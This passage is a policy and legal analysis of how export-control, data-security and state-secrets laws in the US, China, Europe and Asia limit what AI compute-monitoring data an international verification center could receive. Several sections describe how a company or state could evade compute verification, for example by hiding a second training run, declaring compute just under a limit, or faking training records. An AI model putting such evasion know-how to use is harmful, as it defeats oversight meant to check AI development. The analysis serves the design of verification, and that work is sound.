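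The draft does not cover ordinary use of Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, or technology already in the public domain. The Commerce Ministry also promised simpler licensing for open-source exports and for Chinese companies that run their own computing centers abroad, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). None of these examples includes reports to an international body. The ministries took comments until November 15, but exporters had to start registering certain transfers the day the draft appeared.

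### Meta's purchase of Manus

Chinese officials have already stopped one large transfer of AI technology. In December 2025, Meta announced that it would buy Manus, which makes AI agents, for more than $2 billion. Manus had Chinese founders but had moved its headquarters to Singapore and closed its operations in China. The Commerce Ministry announced an assessment of the purchase on January 8, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of the Foreign Investment Security Review Mechanism issued prohibition decision*. The ministry said it would check whether the purchase complied with the laws on export control, technology exports and overseas investment.

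In a one-line announcement on April 27 (Crellin 2026, *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*), the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, said its office for foreign-investment security reviews had prohibited Meta's purchase of Manus and ordered the parties to undo it. By June, Meta had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus (Lee 2026, *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny*). In August, Manus said it would operate independently again and delete some user data (Stanciuc 2026, *'Independent company': Manus leaves Meta after China block*).

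The final decision rested on investment law, so it does not show how officials would apply the technology catalogue to a model or an agent. Zhou (2026), a Beijing lawyer, infers in *The Meta-Manus deal* that officials were worried about the transfer of algorithms and system designs developed in China, the movement of data and staff, and the attempt to avoid Chinese rules by relocating. Zhou expects regulators to consider where a company's technology and people came from, as well as where it is headquartered. A Chinese company therefore could not safely assume that reporting through a Singapore subsidiary would avoid the need for approval in Beijing.

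### Important data, core data and state secrets

China's Data Security Law of 2021 creates two categories of sensitive data. Officials define "important data" as data that could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health if leaked or misused. "Core data" is a stricter category for matters such as national security and the lifelines of the economy. Before sending important data abroad, a company needs a security assessment from the Cyberspace Administration of China, which normally has 45 working days to complete it.

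A 2024 rule eased this requirement, so companies only have to apply for an assessment of important data if the authorities have notified them that they hold it or have publicly designated it. A private company could therefore probably send its own chip count abroad today. But the authorities could change that with a notice, and they would have a stronger reason to do so for a register of every AI cluster in China than for one site. A 2024 national standard also lists source code, chip layouts and technical parameters as examples of data that may be important.

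Companies may respond to such laws by withholding even data that isn't specifically banned from export. Ships, for example, broadcast their positions by radio, and companies on shore collect and sell the signals. In November 2021, as China's new data laws came into force, the number of signals available from Chinese coastal stations fell by about 90 percent. No published rule had specifically banned their export, but analysts thought the Chinese suppliers had stopped sharing them as a precaution.

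The Data Security Law also forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. An international center probably wouldn't count as either kind of body. But BIS enforces US export controls, so an operator that knew BIS would receive its files would have reason to ask for approval.

Supply-chain records carry another risk. The law firm Zhong Lun, in *China Upgrades Regulations on Industrial & Supply Chain Security*, calls part of China's newer supply-chain rules a direct counter to foreign-mandated audits that violate Chinese law. It also notes that China took countermeasures in 2023 against an American firm (Kharon) for allegedly collecting sensitive information on Xinjiang.

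China's State Secrets Law, revised in 2024, covers fields including defense, foreign affairs, the economy, and science and technology. If it is unclear whether something is secret, national or provincial secrecy authorities decide. A military cluster's location and computing power would very likely be secret. Under the criminal law, giving foreigners unpublished "intelligence" that affects national security can also be a crime, even if nobody has classified it.

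China could treat a chip register listing server locations as a secret just as easily as it did a database of oil and gas wells. In 2010 a Beijing court sentenced Xue Feng, an American geologist, to eight years in prison for arranging the sale of the database, which gave the locations of more than 30,000 Chinese wells. His defenders said officials had classified it only after the sale.

### Seven classes of data from a Chinese operator

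| | Class of data | Approval the operator might need | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chip production, ownership and location records | Security assessment if important data; special clearance if secret | Cyberspace Administration; secrecy authorities |
| 2 | Cluster totals | Same, mainly for state or military clusters | Same |
| 3 | Cluster design | Dual-use license if listed; technology license if the draft takes effect | Commerce Ministry; provincial commerce department |
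| 4 | Training declarations | Probably none, unless officials designate them important | Cyberspace Administration |
| 5 | Training configurations | Under the draft, a license for the largest models and a ban for some | Commerce and science authorities |
| 6 | Logs, weight snapshots and model weights | Same as class 5, plus an assessment if they contain important data or enough personal data | Same, plus Cyberspace Administration |
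| 7 | Evaluation and incident reports | License if they contain controlled technology; no undisclosed software flaws | Commerce Ministry; industry ministry |

Before sharing a cluster design, the operator would have to check whether its machine is on China's dual-use list. China has required licenses for some high-performance computers since 2015. If the machine is listed, its wiring plans and cooling drawings might count as "data related to" it, whether or not they are peculiarly responsible for its performance.

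Chinese rules from 2021 directly limit what incident reports sent abroad can contain. Nobody may give details of undisclosed flaws in network products to foreign organizations or individuals other than the product's maker. A Chinese developer could therefore warn an American software maker about a flaw in its product, but could not send the same details to the center until they were public.

### Treaties and inspections under Chinese law

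Chinese export law gives officials some scope to take an AI agreement into account. The Export Control Law includes "international obligations and commitments" among the factors officials must weigh when they decide on a license, and it allows cooperation under treaties. The Data Security Law likewise requires officials to consider treaties when they handle requests from foreign courts and police. Neither law exempts a company from applying for approval on these grounds. The catalogue's guiding principles mention treaties only as a reason to prohibit or restrict exports.

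A simpler route is possible for dual-use items. For certain exports, such as equipment going back to its owner after repair, the exporter only has to register each export and obtain a certificate. The State Council's regulation does not list treaty reports among these exports, but it lets the Commerce Ministry add others. The ministry could add the center's standard forms. Other agencies would have to deal with important data and state secrets separately.

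Chinese law also restricts site visits. If a foreign government asks a Chinese company for a visit or inspection related to export controls, the company must report the request immediately and may not agree without the Commerce Ministry's consent. A company that agrees without consent can be fined up to 3 million yuan and, in the worst cases, must suspend operations. A visit from an international center under an AI agreement is not obviously covered, because the center is not a foreign government and its purpose is not export control. A company would still want written consent, especially if one of the inspectors worked for BIS.

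China could also slow approvals during a trade dispute. Its Export Control Law allows countermeasures against countries that abuse export controls to harm China. In a 2026 study for the Dutch government, Qiao-Franco, Creemers and colleagues conclude that the Chinese system exists mainly to deter and coerce in economic warfare. If Washington tightened its chip rules, Beijing could easily delay monthly monitoring reports.

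### The Wassenaar notes in European and British law

Most US allies base their control lists on the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary agreement that dates from 1996 and has 42 member states, not including China. The arrangement's General Technology Note uses the same idea of "required" technology as the EAR, and defines technology as specific information necessary for developing, producing or using a product. Chip counts and training dates should therefore fall outside allied controls for much the same reason as in the United States.

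The note exempts information in the public domain and basic scientific research, meaning work that aims mainly at new knowledge of fundamental principles, not at a practical goal. A joint project on estimating a cluster's best possible utilization has a practical goal, so European researchers might not qualify even though American ones could under the EAR. The Europeans could publish the results freely if the paper contained no controlled technology, but they would have to be more careful about what they exchanged beforehand.

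The European Union's 2021 dual-use regulation copies these notes and most of the Wassenaar list. National governments issue the licenses. Wassenaar decides by consensus and Russia belongs to it, so members have struggled to agree on new controls since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. The EU still added items such as quantum computers and chipmaking equipment to its own list in November 2025.

The EU's long-standing entry for computers covers those above 70 teraflops in 64-bit calculations, a different measure from the American one for AI chips. The total is first multiplied by 0.9 for certain vector processors and 0.3 for other processors. Eight Nvidia H200s, at 67 teraflops each, reach 536 teraflops, or about 161 with the lower weighting, so an H200 server exceeds the threshold. Eight of the newer B300s reach only 10 teraflops before weighting. The plan for an older AI server may therefore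 describe a listed computer while the plan for a newer, more powerful one does not, unless officials treat the whole cluster as one computer.

The EU regulation treats sending a file out of the EU, or making it available electronically to someone outside, as an export. It has no general equivalent of the American deemed export. A German company could usually send a network plan to a center in The Hague without a license, and a Chinese analyst could read it there. The center would need a license to give an official in Beijing access to a listed file.

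Technical assistance, such as explaining how to repair or operate a listed item, has separate rules. It can need authorization if it is for weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses, even when the foreigner receiving it is only visiting the EU. Member-state authorities carrying out official duties are exempt, so a Dutch government engineer could brief inspectors more easily than a company engineer could. The regulation has no general exemption for international inspections, but licensing officials must take treaty obligations into account.

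British law still follows the older EU rules closely. It also controls some transfers inside the United Kingdom if the technology is for weapons of mass destruction. Since 2022, it has allowed the government to require licenses for unlisted items going to Chinese military users. The government can also publish open general licenses, which any company can use if it meets the conditions. One of these could cover reports under a named AI agreement without a new act of Parliament.

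### Chip data from Asia and the Netherlands

Most records of chip production come from outside the United States, so the laws of a few allies matter more than the size of their AI industries suggests.

The Netherlands controls exports of advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon, and the associated technology. A verifier might use a machine's logs to estimate how many wafers a factory had processed. The Dutch maker could probably help interpret a simple count, but it would have to check whether it needed a license before explaining how the machine achieves its precision.

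Japan added 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment to its controls in 2023. Its rules on transfers inside the country depend mainly on the recipient's residence, but since 2022 they have also covered residents under strong foreign influence, such as someone who works for a foreign government. A Chinese official posted to an office of the center in Tokyo would very likely be covered.

South Korean companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory in AI chips. South Korea protects certain memory designs and production methods as "national core technology". A company that developed such technology with government money needs approval to export it, and other companies must report the export beforehand. Korean law also treats giving strategic technology to a foreigner as a transfer, wherever it happens.

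Taiwan is the most awkward case because its factories produce most of the world's advanced AI chips. Since 2022, people who illegally pass "national core key technologies" to China or other foreign parties have faced up to 12 years in prison under Taiwanese law. These technologies include methods for making chips at 14 nanometers and below. A wafer count would not reveal such a method. But China opposes Taiwan's membership in international bodies, so the center might have no formal way to receive the count. An American chip designer could report how many chips it had ordered from Taiwan, but the center could not check that number against the factory's own figures.

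| Regime | Who approves exports | If a foreign analyst reads a controlled file inside the country |
|---|---|---|
| United States | BIS for most civilian items | Can be a deemed export |
| China | Commerce Ministry, with separate data and secrecy authorities | An export if a Chinese person or company provides it |
| EU, including the Netherlands | National governments | Usually not an export |
| United Kingdom | Export Control Joint Unit | Controlled mainly for weapons of mass destruction |
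| Japan | Economy ministry | Depends on residence and foreign influence |
| South Korea | Industry ministry | Can be a controlled transfer |
| Taiwan | Economics ministry | Can be a crime if it involves core technology |

### One file, two governments

American export rules still apply to US-origin technology abroad, so an ally's license may not be enough. Suppose a Dutch company runs a cluster of H200s and has a detailed network plan from its American supplier. The company sends the plan to a center in The Hague, where a Chinese analyst opens it, and an official in Beijing later downloads a copy.

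Under EU law, sending the plan to the center and giving the analyst access to it usually need no license. Under the EAR, sending the plan to the center is a transfer to a new recipient, which may break the conditions on which the Dutch company received it. The analyst's access is a deemed reexport, although BIS's exclusion for AI chip technology may cover it. The download in Beijing is an export under EU law and a reexport under US law. If the plan is listed technology in both systems, the download needs a license from each government, and either can refuse.

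The Dutch company has more freedom to share information it produces itself. Its power readings and chip count are not American technology merely because they describe American chips. A wiring plan drawn by its own engineers is harder to classify, because they may have copied controlled details from the supplier's manuals. If they did, the plan may still fall outside the EAR under BIS's 25 percent rule for mixed technology.

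Chinese law could add a third government whose approval a company needs. The State Council's regulation allows the Commerce Ministry to apply its rules abroad to foreign-made items that contain certain Chinese items or rely on certain Chinese technology. In October 2025, China announced such controls on foreign products containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths, then suspended them the next month. If the ministry imposed similar controls on AI cluster technology, a European company using a Chinese network design might need approval from both its own government and Beijing. It might also need Washington's approval if the plan contained enough controlled American technology.

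## Which data an international system could pool

One monthly report can contain a chip count that anyone may send to Beijing and a network plan that needs a license. If the company sorts the data first, it can send the count without waiting for the plan's license. The table sorts such data for an American company reporting to a center with Chinese members. It applies the rules as of early December 2026, and no agency has ruled on these classifications.

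| Class of data | Likely shareable now | Shareable with government authorization | Needing a new exemption | Unlikely to be shared under any rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Chip records | Serial numbers, owners, site addresses, production totals | Locations of government sites | None | Fabrication recipes |
| 2. Cluster totals | Chip count, peak compute, monthly power draw | Totals for government clusters | None | Totals for secret military clusters |
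| 3. Cluster design | Outline of the network, link speeds, general cooling design | A full network plan, sent once | Full plans in routine reports; what inspectors see and hear on site | Chip circuit designs |
| 4. Training declarations | Dates, total compute | Declarations of government runs | None | Details of secret military runs |
| 5. Training configurations | Published architectures; settings and data mix, if the company agrees | Detailed hardware layout, sent once | Hardware layouts that inspectors read during a rerun | Code that reveals an unreleased chip |
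| 6. Logs and weights | Published weights; encrypted logs stored in a neutral country | Snapshots for one agreed rerun | Logs that foreign inspectors read on site | Finished weights of the best closed models |
| 7. Test and incident reports | Scores, general methods, basic incident notices | A report with controlled biological or cyber detail | Regular exchange of such reports | Weapons designs, classified nuclear results |

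Government authorization here means either an individual license or a transfer by a US agency under License Exception GOV. The column for new exemptions lists data that inspectors or analysts would need too often for case-by-case permission to be practical.

The last column depends on developers' willingness to share as well as on the law. The EAR probably don't require a license for closed weights, but no developer would willingly give its best model to a rival. Even for a few snapshots, a company would want written clearance, because the Commerce Department has already restricted closed models by letter.

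Some items in the first column, such as training settings, are EAR99, so the company could still send them only to a named civilian recipient. A Chinese operator might need Beijing's approval to share other items in that column, even a chip count. If the agreement required both countries to report the same things, each item could be shared only as far as the stricter country's law allowed.

### What the center learns about one cluster

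Sharing only data from the first column, the company could give the center the serial numbers of its 100,000 chips, the site's address, its peak compute of 10²⁰ operations per second and its monthly power draw of 140 megawatts. It could outline the network, much as Meta did for its Llama 3 cluster. It could declare a 25-day training run of 10²⁶ operations and later report that the model solved 41 of 60 biology tasks. It could also store encrypted logs at the center so that any later changes to them could be detected.

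The center could pass nearly all of this to a civilian ministry in Beijing. China could not open the encrypted logs or keep a copy of them.

| Possible violation | Could the center detect it from these data? |
|---|---|
| The company moves chips to a secret site | Probably, if inspectors check serial numbers |
| The company owns more computing power than a cap allows | Yes for registered chips; finding hidden ones takes a separate search |
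| The company declares a run above the limit | Yes, from the declaration |
| The company uses chips that it reported as switched off | Probably, from the power draw |
| The company understates the size of a run | Only if the gap is large |
| The company trains a second model and says the chips were serving customers | No |
| The company tests one model and releases another | No |

Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors check a random sample of chips. If the company had moved 2,000 of its chips elsewhere, inspectors looking for 200 randomly chosen serial numbers would have about a 98 percent chance of finding at least one missing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates such inspections as deployable now, but warns that they take a lot of labor and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Without cameras, the company could move the chips after the inspectors left.

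The center could also catch a careless lie about a training run. If the company declared only 2 × 10²⁵ operations over the same 25 days, that would imply its chips ran at about 9 percent of their peak speed, and the center would ask why. But if it performed 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations and declared 9.5 × 10²⁵, just under a limit of 10²⁶, the implied speed would fall only from 51 to 44 percent of peak. Both speeds are plausible for a real run, so this check would not expose the lie.

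The most serious gap is that a second training run could go undetected. The cluster has 216 million chip-hours over 90 days. The declared run took 60 million, and the company says it spent the other 156 million answering customers' questions, but that would be enough for two more runs of the same size. The power meter offers limited help, because Scher and Thiergart expect that a state could disguise training as ordinary use, for example by slowing it by 20 percent. That would add less than a week to a 25-day run.

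More accurate chip records would not close this gap. Baker and colleagues point out that a state planning to cheat will try to evade whichever check it is most likely to get past. If the center had a 98 percent chance of noticing missing chips but only a 5 percent chance of noticing a hidden run, a cheating company would leave the chips where they were and hide the run.

### What cluster designs and weight snapshots would add

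To rule out a hidden run, the center has to estimate how fast the cluster could train a model. Baker and colleagues report that chips can run at from below 1 percent to around 90 percent of their peak, depending on the work, the hardware and the software. If the center knew nothing about the cluster and assumed 90 percent, a forbidden run would need only about 31 million chip-hours, and the company would have to account for about 86 percent of its 90-day total.

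If the design data justified an estimate of 50 percent, that share would fall to about three-quarters. The center could also use an estimate from similar clusters, with a larger margin of error. Withholding the design therefore makes it harder, but not necessarily impossible, for an honest company to prove its case.

Cluster design could make some of the more secret data unnecessary. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a cluster into pods of perhaps 128 chips. Chips within a pod would have fast connections, but the links between pods would be too slow for them to train a large model together. The pods could still answer text prompts. The 100,000-chip cluster would have about 780 pods, and inspectors could check the links with cameras and site visits, without seeing any code.

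This check doesn't require weights or code, the files that companies guard most closely, but it does require details of the wiring, which export law is more likely to cover. An outline could show where the slow links are supposed to be, but inspectors would still have to see the cables, so site visits need an exemption. Slow links would also limit legitimate work that moves a lot of data, such as generating video.

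*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) instead proposes monitoring the connection between a data center and the outside world. The company would have to describe that connection but not every cable inside the building, so the legal burden would probably be lighter. However, the monitor would not capture traffic that stays inside, and a cluster of 100,000 chips can train a large model on its own.

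Without weight snapshots, nobody can rerun part of the training, so the company could have invented its account of the declared run. The center also could not tell whether the score of 41 out of 60 belonged to the model that the company released. Snapshots alone are not enough, because a cheater could join records from different runs or write training code that only loads numbers computed earlier, as Baker and colleagues describe. To catch this, a verifier needs the training code as well as evidence that the company chose the model's starting values and the order of its data at random.

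Employees could supply some of the missing information with little legal risk. Baker and colleagues counted 529 listed contributors to Llama 3, including 222 core contributors, and suggest letting staff privately check their employer's declarations and tell the verifier if something is wrong. An engineer who says "there was a second run in May" is reporting an event, which is no more "technology" under export controls than the start date in a training declaration, although an explanation of how the run worked might be. It is unclear how well this would work in a state that chose a small, loyal team and watched it closely.

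### Three ways to organize access

Suppose ten companies each send the center one controlled file on cluster design every month, and the agreement has 20 member states.

Giving every member the raw data is the most burdensome of the three options. The center would receive 120 files a year and make 2,400 deliveries to members. Many deliveries to US allies might need no license, but the 120 to China would need a license or an exemption. The companies would also have to consider the rules on military-intelligence recipients and remove any weapons data. China's operators would need Beijing's permission for the center to pass on their controlled files.

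If only the center's staff see the raw data, the 120 deliveries to the center still need authorization. Members receive findings, which are outside the EAR as long as they contain no technical detail. The legal work shifts to clearing the center's employees. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) gives the example of a technical body staffed by representatives of certain member states but leaves the body's design open. Under BIS's screening rules, permanent employees would be easier to clear than representatives on loan from a government.

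If the data stay in the country and only results leave, the company exports no controlled files. Scher suggests having an AI system review a developer's code, experiment logs and research documents and report only what is relevant to compliance. A report that the code contains a new training method would probably need no license, but an explanation of the method might count as technology under export rules. Baker and colleagues note that a test could output a single yes or no, while even a few kilobytes might be enough to leak an algorithm. Scher also warns that inspectors would have to confirm that the right review took place every time and that nobody could trick the AI reviewer.

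Keeping the data at home does not remove every license requirement, because foreign inspectors may still see controlled hardware and the corresponding checks in China might need American equipment.

The agreement could use all three arrangements. Chip records, cluster totals and training declarations could go to every member, while cluster designs could go only to the center's staff. Logs and weight snapshots could stay in the country where the training took place. This would limit licensing to the files that need it, but the center would need separate accounts and storage rules for each group.

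### If declarations are enough

Some argue that export law is a minor barrier because most declarations are not technology. This assumes that states can lawfully exchange declarations and that declarations are enough to verify the agreement the states want.

The US rules largely support the first assumption, though Chinese law could still block a chip register. The second assumption depends on what the agreement limits. Baker and colleagues explain that a cap on how much computing power each party owns requires only declarations of ownership and a search for hidden clusters, so nobody has to know what the chips are doing.

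*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI, a research group, used public information to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. But Epoch AI identified the facilities housing only about 15 percent of the chips. A shared register could add the missing addresses without revealing how to build a chip.

The United States may also develop some of the tools for its own purposes. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines checks that could be in place within about a year to show where exported chips are, who uses them and for what. Avellar and Grunewald note that the same checks could help monitor international agreements.

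The best objection is that states may need an agreement other than a cap on chip ownership. A country could stay below the cap and still train a dangerous model, since the cap does not restrict how it uses its chips. If the agreement limited training or required safety tests, the center would need evidence from inside the cluster. The argument is convincing for a first agreement on chip numbers but much weaker for rules on how countries use chips.

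### Controlled detail and cautious lawyers

A second argument is that export law is a serious barrier, because the deeper checks need controlled information and companies unsure of the law will withhold more than it requires.

Most of what a verifier needs to rerun training is EAR99, meaning it is subject to US export rules but not on the control list. A company's wish to protect its secrets is therefore often a bigger obstacle than the list. The main exception is chip design files, which Chinese engineers need to fully trust an American chip or its logs.

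The second claim has better support, as the drop in Chinese ship signals after the 2021 data laws suggests. Companies can also resist inspection for commercial reasons. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), the US pharmaceutical industry lobbied in the 1990s against a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing trade secrets. An AI company with the same fear could cite export law to withhold a file, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the legal concern was genuine.

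Supporters of monitoring can reply that careful design would remove much of this barrier. If BIS classified the center's standard forms in advance, companies would have little reason to withhold routine reports, and sealed computers could check the more sensitive files in their home country. The problem of trusting the chips would remain, though external monitoring devices could reduce it.

### Would pooled data help a rival?

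Some barriers may be worth keeping. If the center's data helped China train better models or choose targets in a war, the United States would have good reason to restrict that data, and China could make the same argument about its own.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to examine the first concern. It asks whether joint research could advance dangerous AI in general, help one rival more than the other, reveal sensitive information or give someone a chance to do harm. It applies these questions to safety research on verification methods, shared protocols, shared infrastructure and model evaluations.

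They judge verification and protocols to be the less challenging areas. Verification research mostly looks for ways to confirm existing claims, and a method for proving how much compute a training run used probably would not improve the next model. Protocols mainly write down what all sides already know. Shared infrastructure, however, can serve many purposes, and evaluators may have to reveal how they get the best performance out of a model.

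Bucknall and colleagues also see risks in verification research. Inspectors could learn about a data center's hardware and its weaknesses, and designing a monitoring device might require detailed knowledge of existing chips. A rival could also hide a backdoor in a jointly built tool. They suggest developing the tools openly and paying people to find flaws. Open publication would also take much of the technology outside the EAR.

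In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorized detonation of nuclear weapons. The early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons. A power meter or a method for counting chip-hours might also be simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information, but a monitor built into an advanced chip probably would not be.

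The study is about research, so it does not show that sharing monitoring data would be safe. It also shows that the information that would help a rival is not always the information that export law controls. Bucknall and colleagues cite the instruction to "think step by step", which greatly improved models' performance on many tasks. Such advice could help a rival, but it is unlikely to need a license under the control list. A detailed wiring plan might need one even if the rival already knew how to build a good network. Anyone who wants export law to keep China from catching up therefore has reason to worry about how much useful information it leaves unlisted.

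The center could also help a country use its chips more efficiently without sending it any files. Baker and colleagues suggest that verifiers might assist an honest operator whose chips run less efficiently than the verification method assumes. They acknowledge that this would transfer technology, but they expect limited gains because training often already reaches about half of peak speed. But an operator that went from 40 to 50 percent of peak speed would get a quarter more computing from the same chips.

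The addresses of data centers are the easiest data to send, but a map of every AI data center could help an enemy plan an attack. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union shared the locations of their nuclear weapon bases, and that states can reduce the risk by deterring attacks and protecting the sites. Large clusters are also hard to hide. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably detect data centers above about 10 megawatts, and the company's cluster draws 140 megawatts.

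A register would reveal more about small sites and which company uses which building. That may be a good reason to limit access to the register, but it doesn't support current export controls, which probably don't cover addresses. The center could give members regional totals and disclose a site's exact location only when it sent inspectors.

Defenders of the controls can reasonably argue that a license requirement gives officials time to examine a file before it leaves the country, and that the United States can't take back a network plan once China has it. This justifies caution with detailed designs, but not treating all monitoring data as dangerous, especially when the United States would receive comparable data about China in return.

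### Governments can change their own rules

A fourth argument is that export law matters less than whether the United States and China want an agreement. If they wanted one enough to sign it, they could also change the export rules that stood in its way. Improving those rules would achieve little without that political will.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security can amend its rules within days. An agreement might also make export controls part of the monitoring system. Scher and Thiergart describe an option in which members share a list of countries subject to chip controls and an international authority issues the licenses. Governments that accepted this arrangement would already have agreed to change their export laws.

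Koopmanschap and Barten leave legal, commercial and sovereignty problems outside their analysis. This is a sensible limit for a technical study, but the legal problems remain. BIS controls only some of the rules, and it could later withdraw any exemption it granted. Existing controls can also make an agreement harder to reach. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* lists China's objections to US chip controls, alongside general hostility and fears of espionage, among the reasons an international AI agency might start without China.

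The strongest objection is that engineers would have to do much of the remaining research and testing before any treaty existed, and therefore under today's export rules. If American engineers can't show their Chinese colleagues how a monitoring device connects to a cluster, the device may not be ready by the time the two governments are ready for a treaty. Engineers from both countries could begin with a test cluster whose network design is already public, since they could study its wiring without a license.
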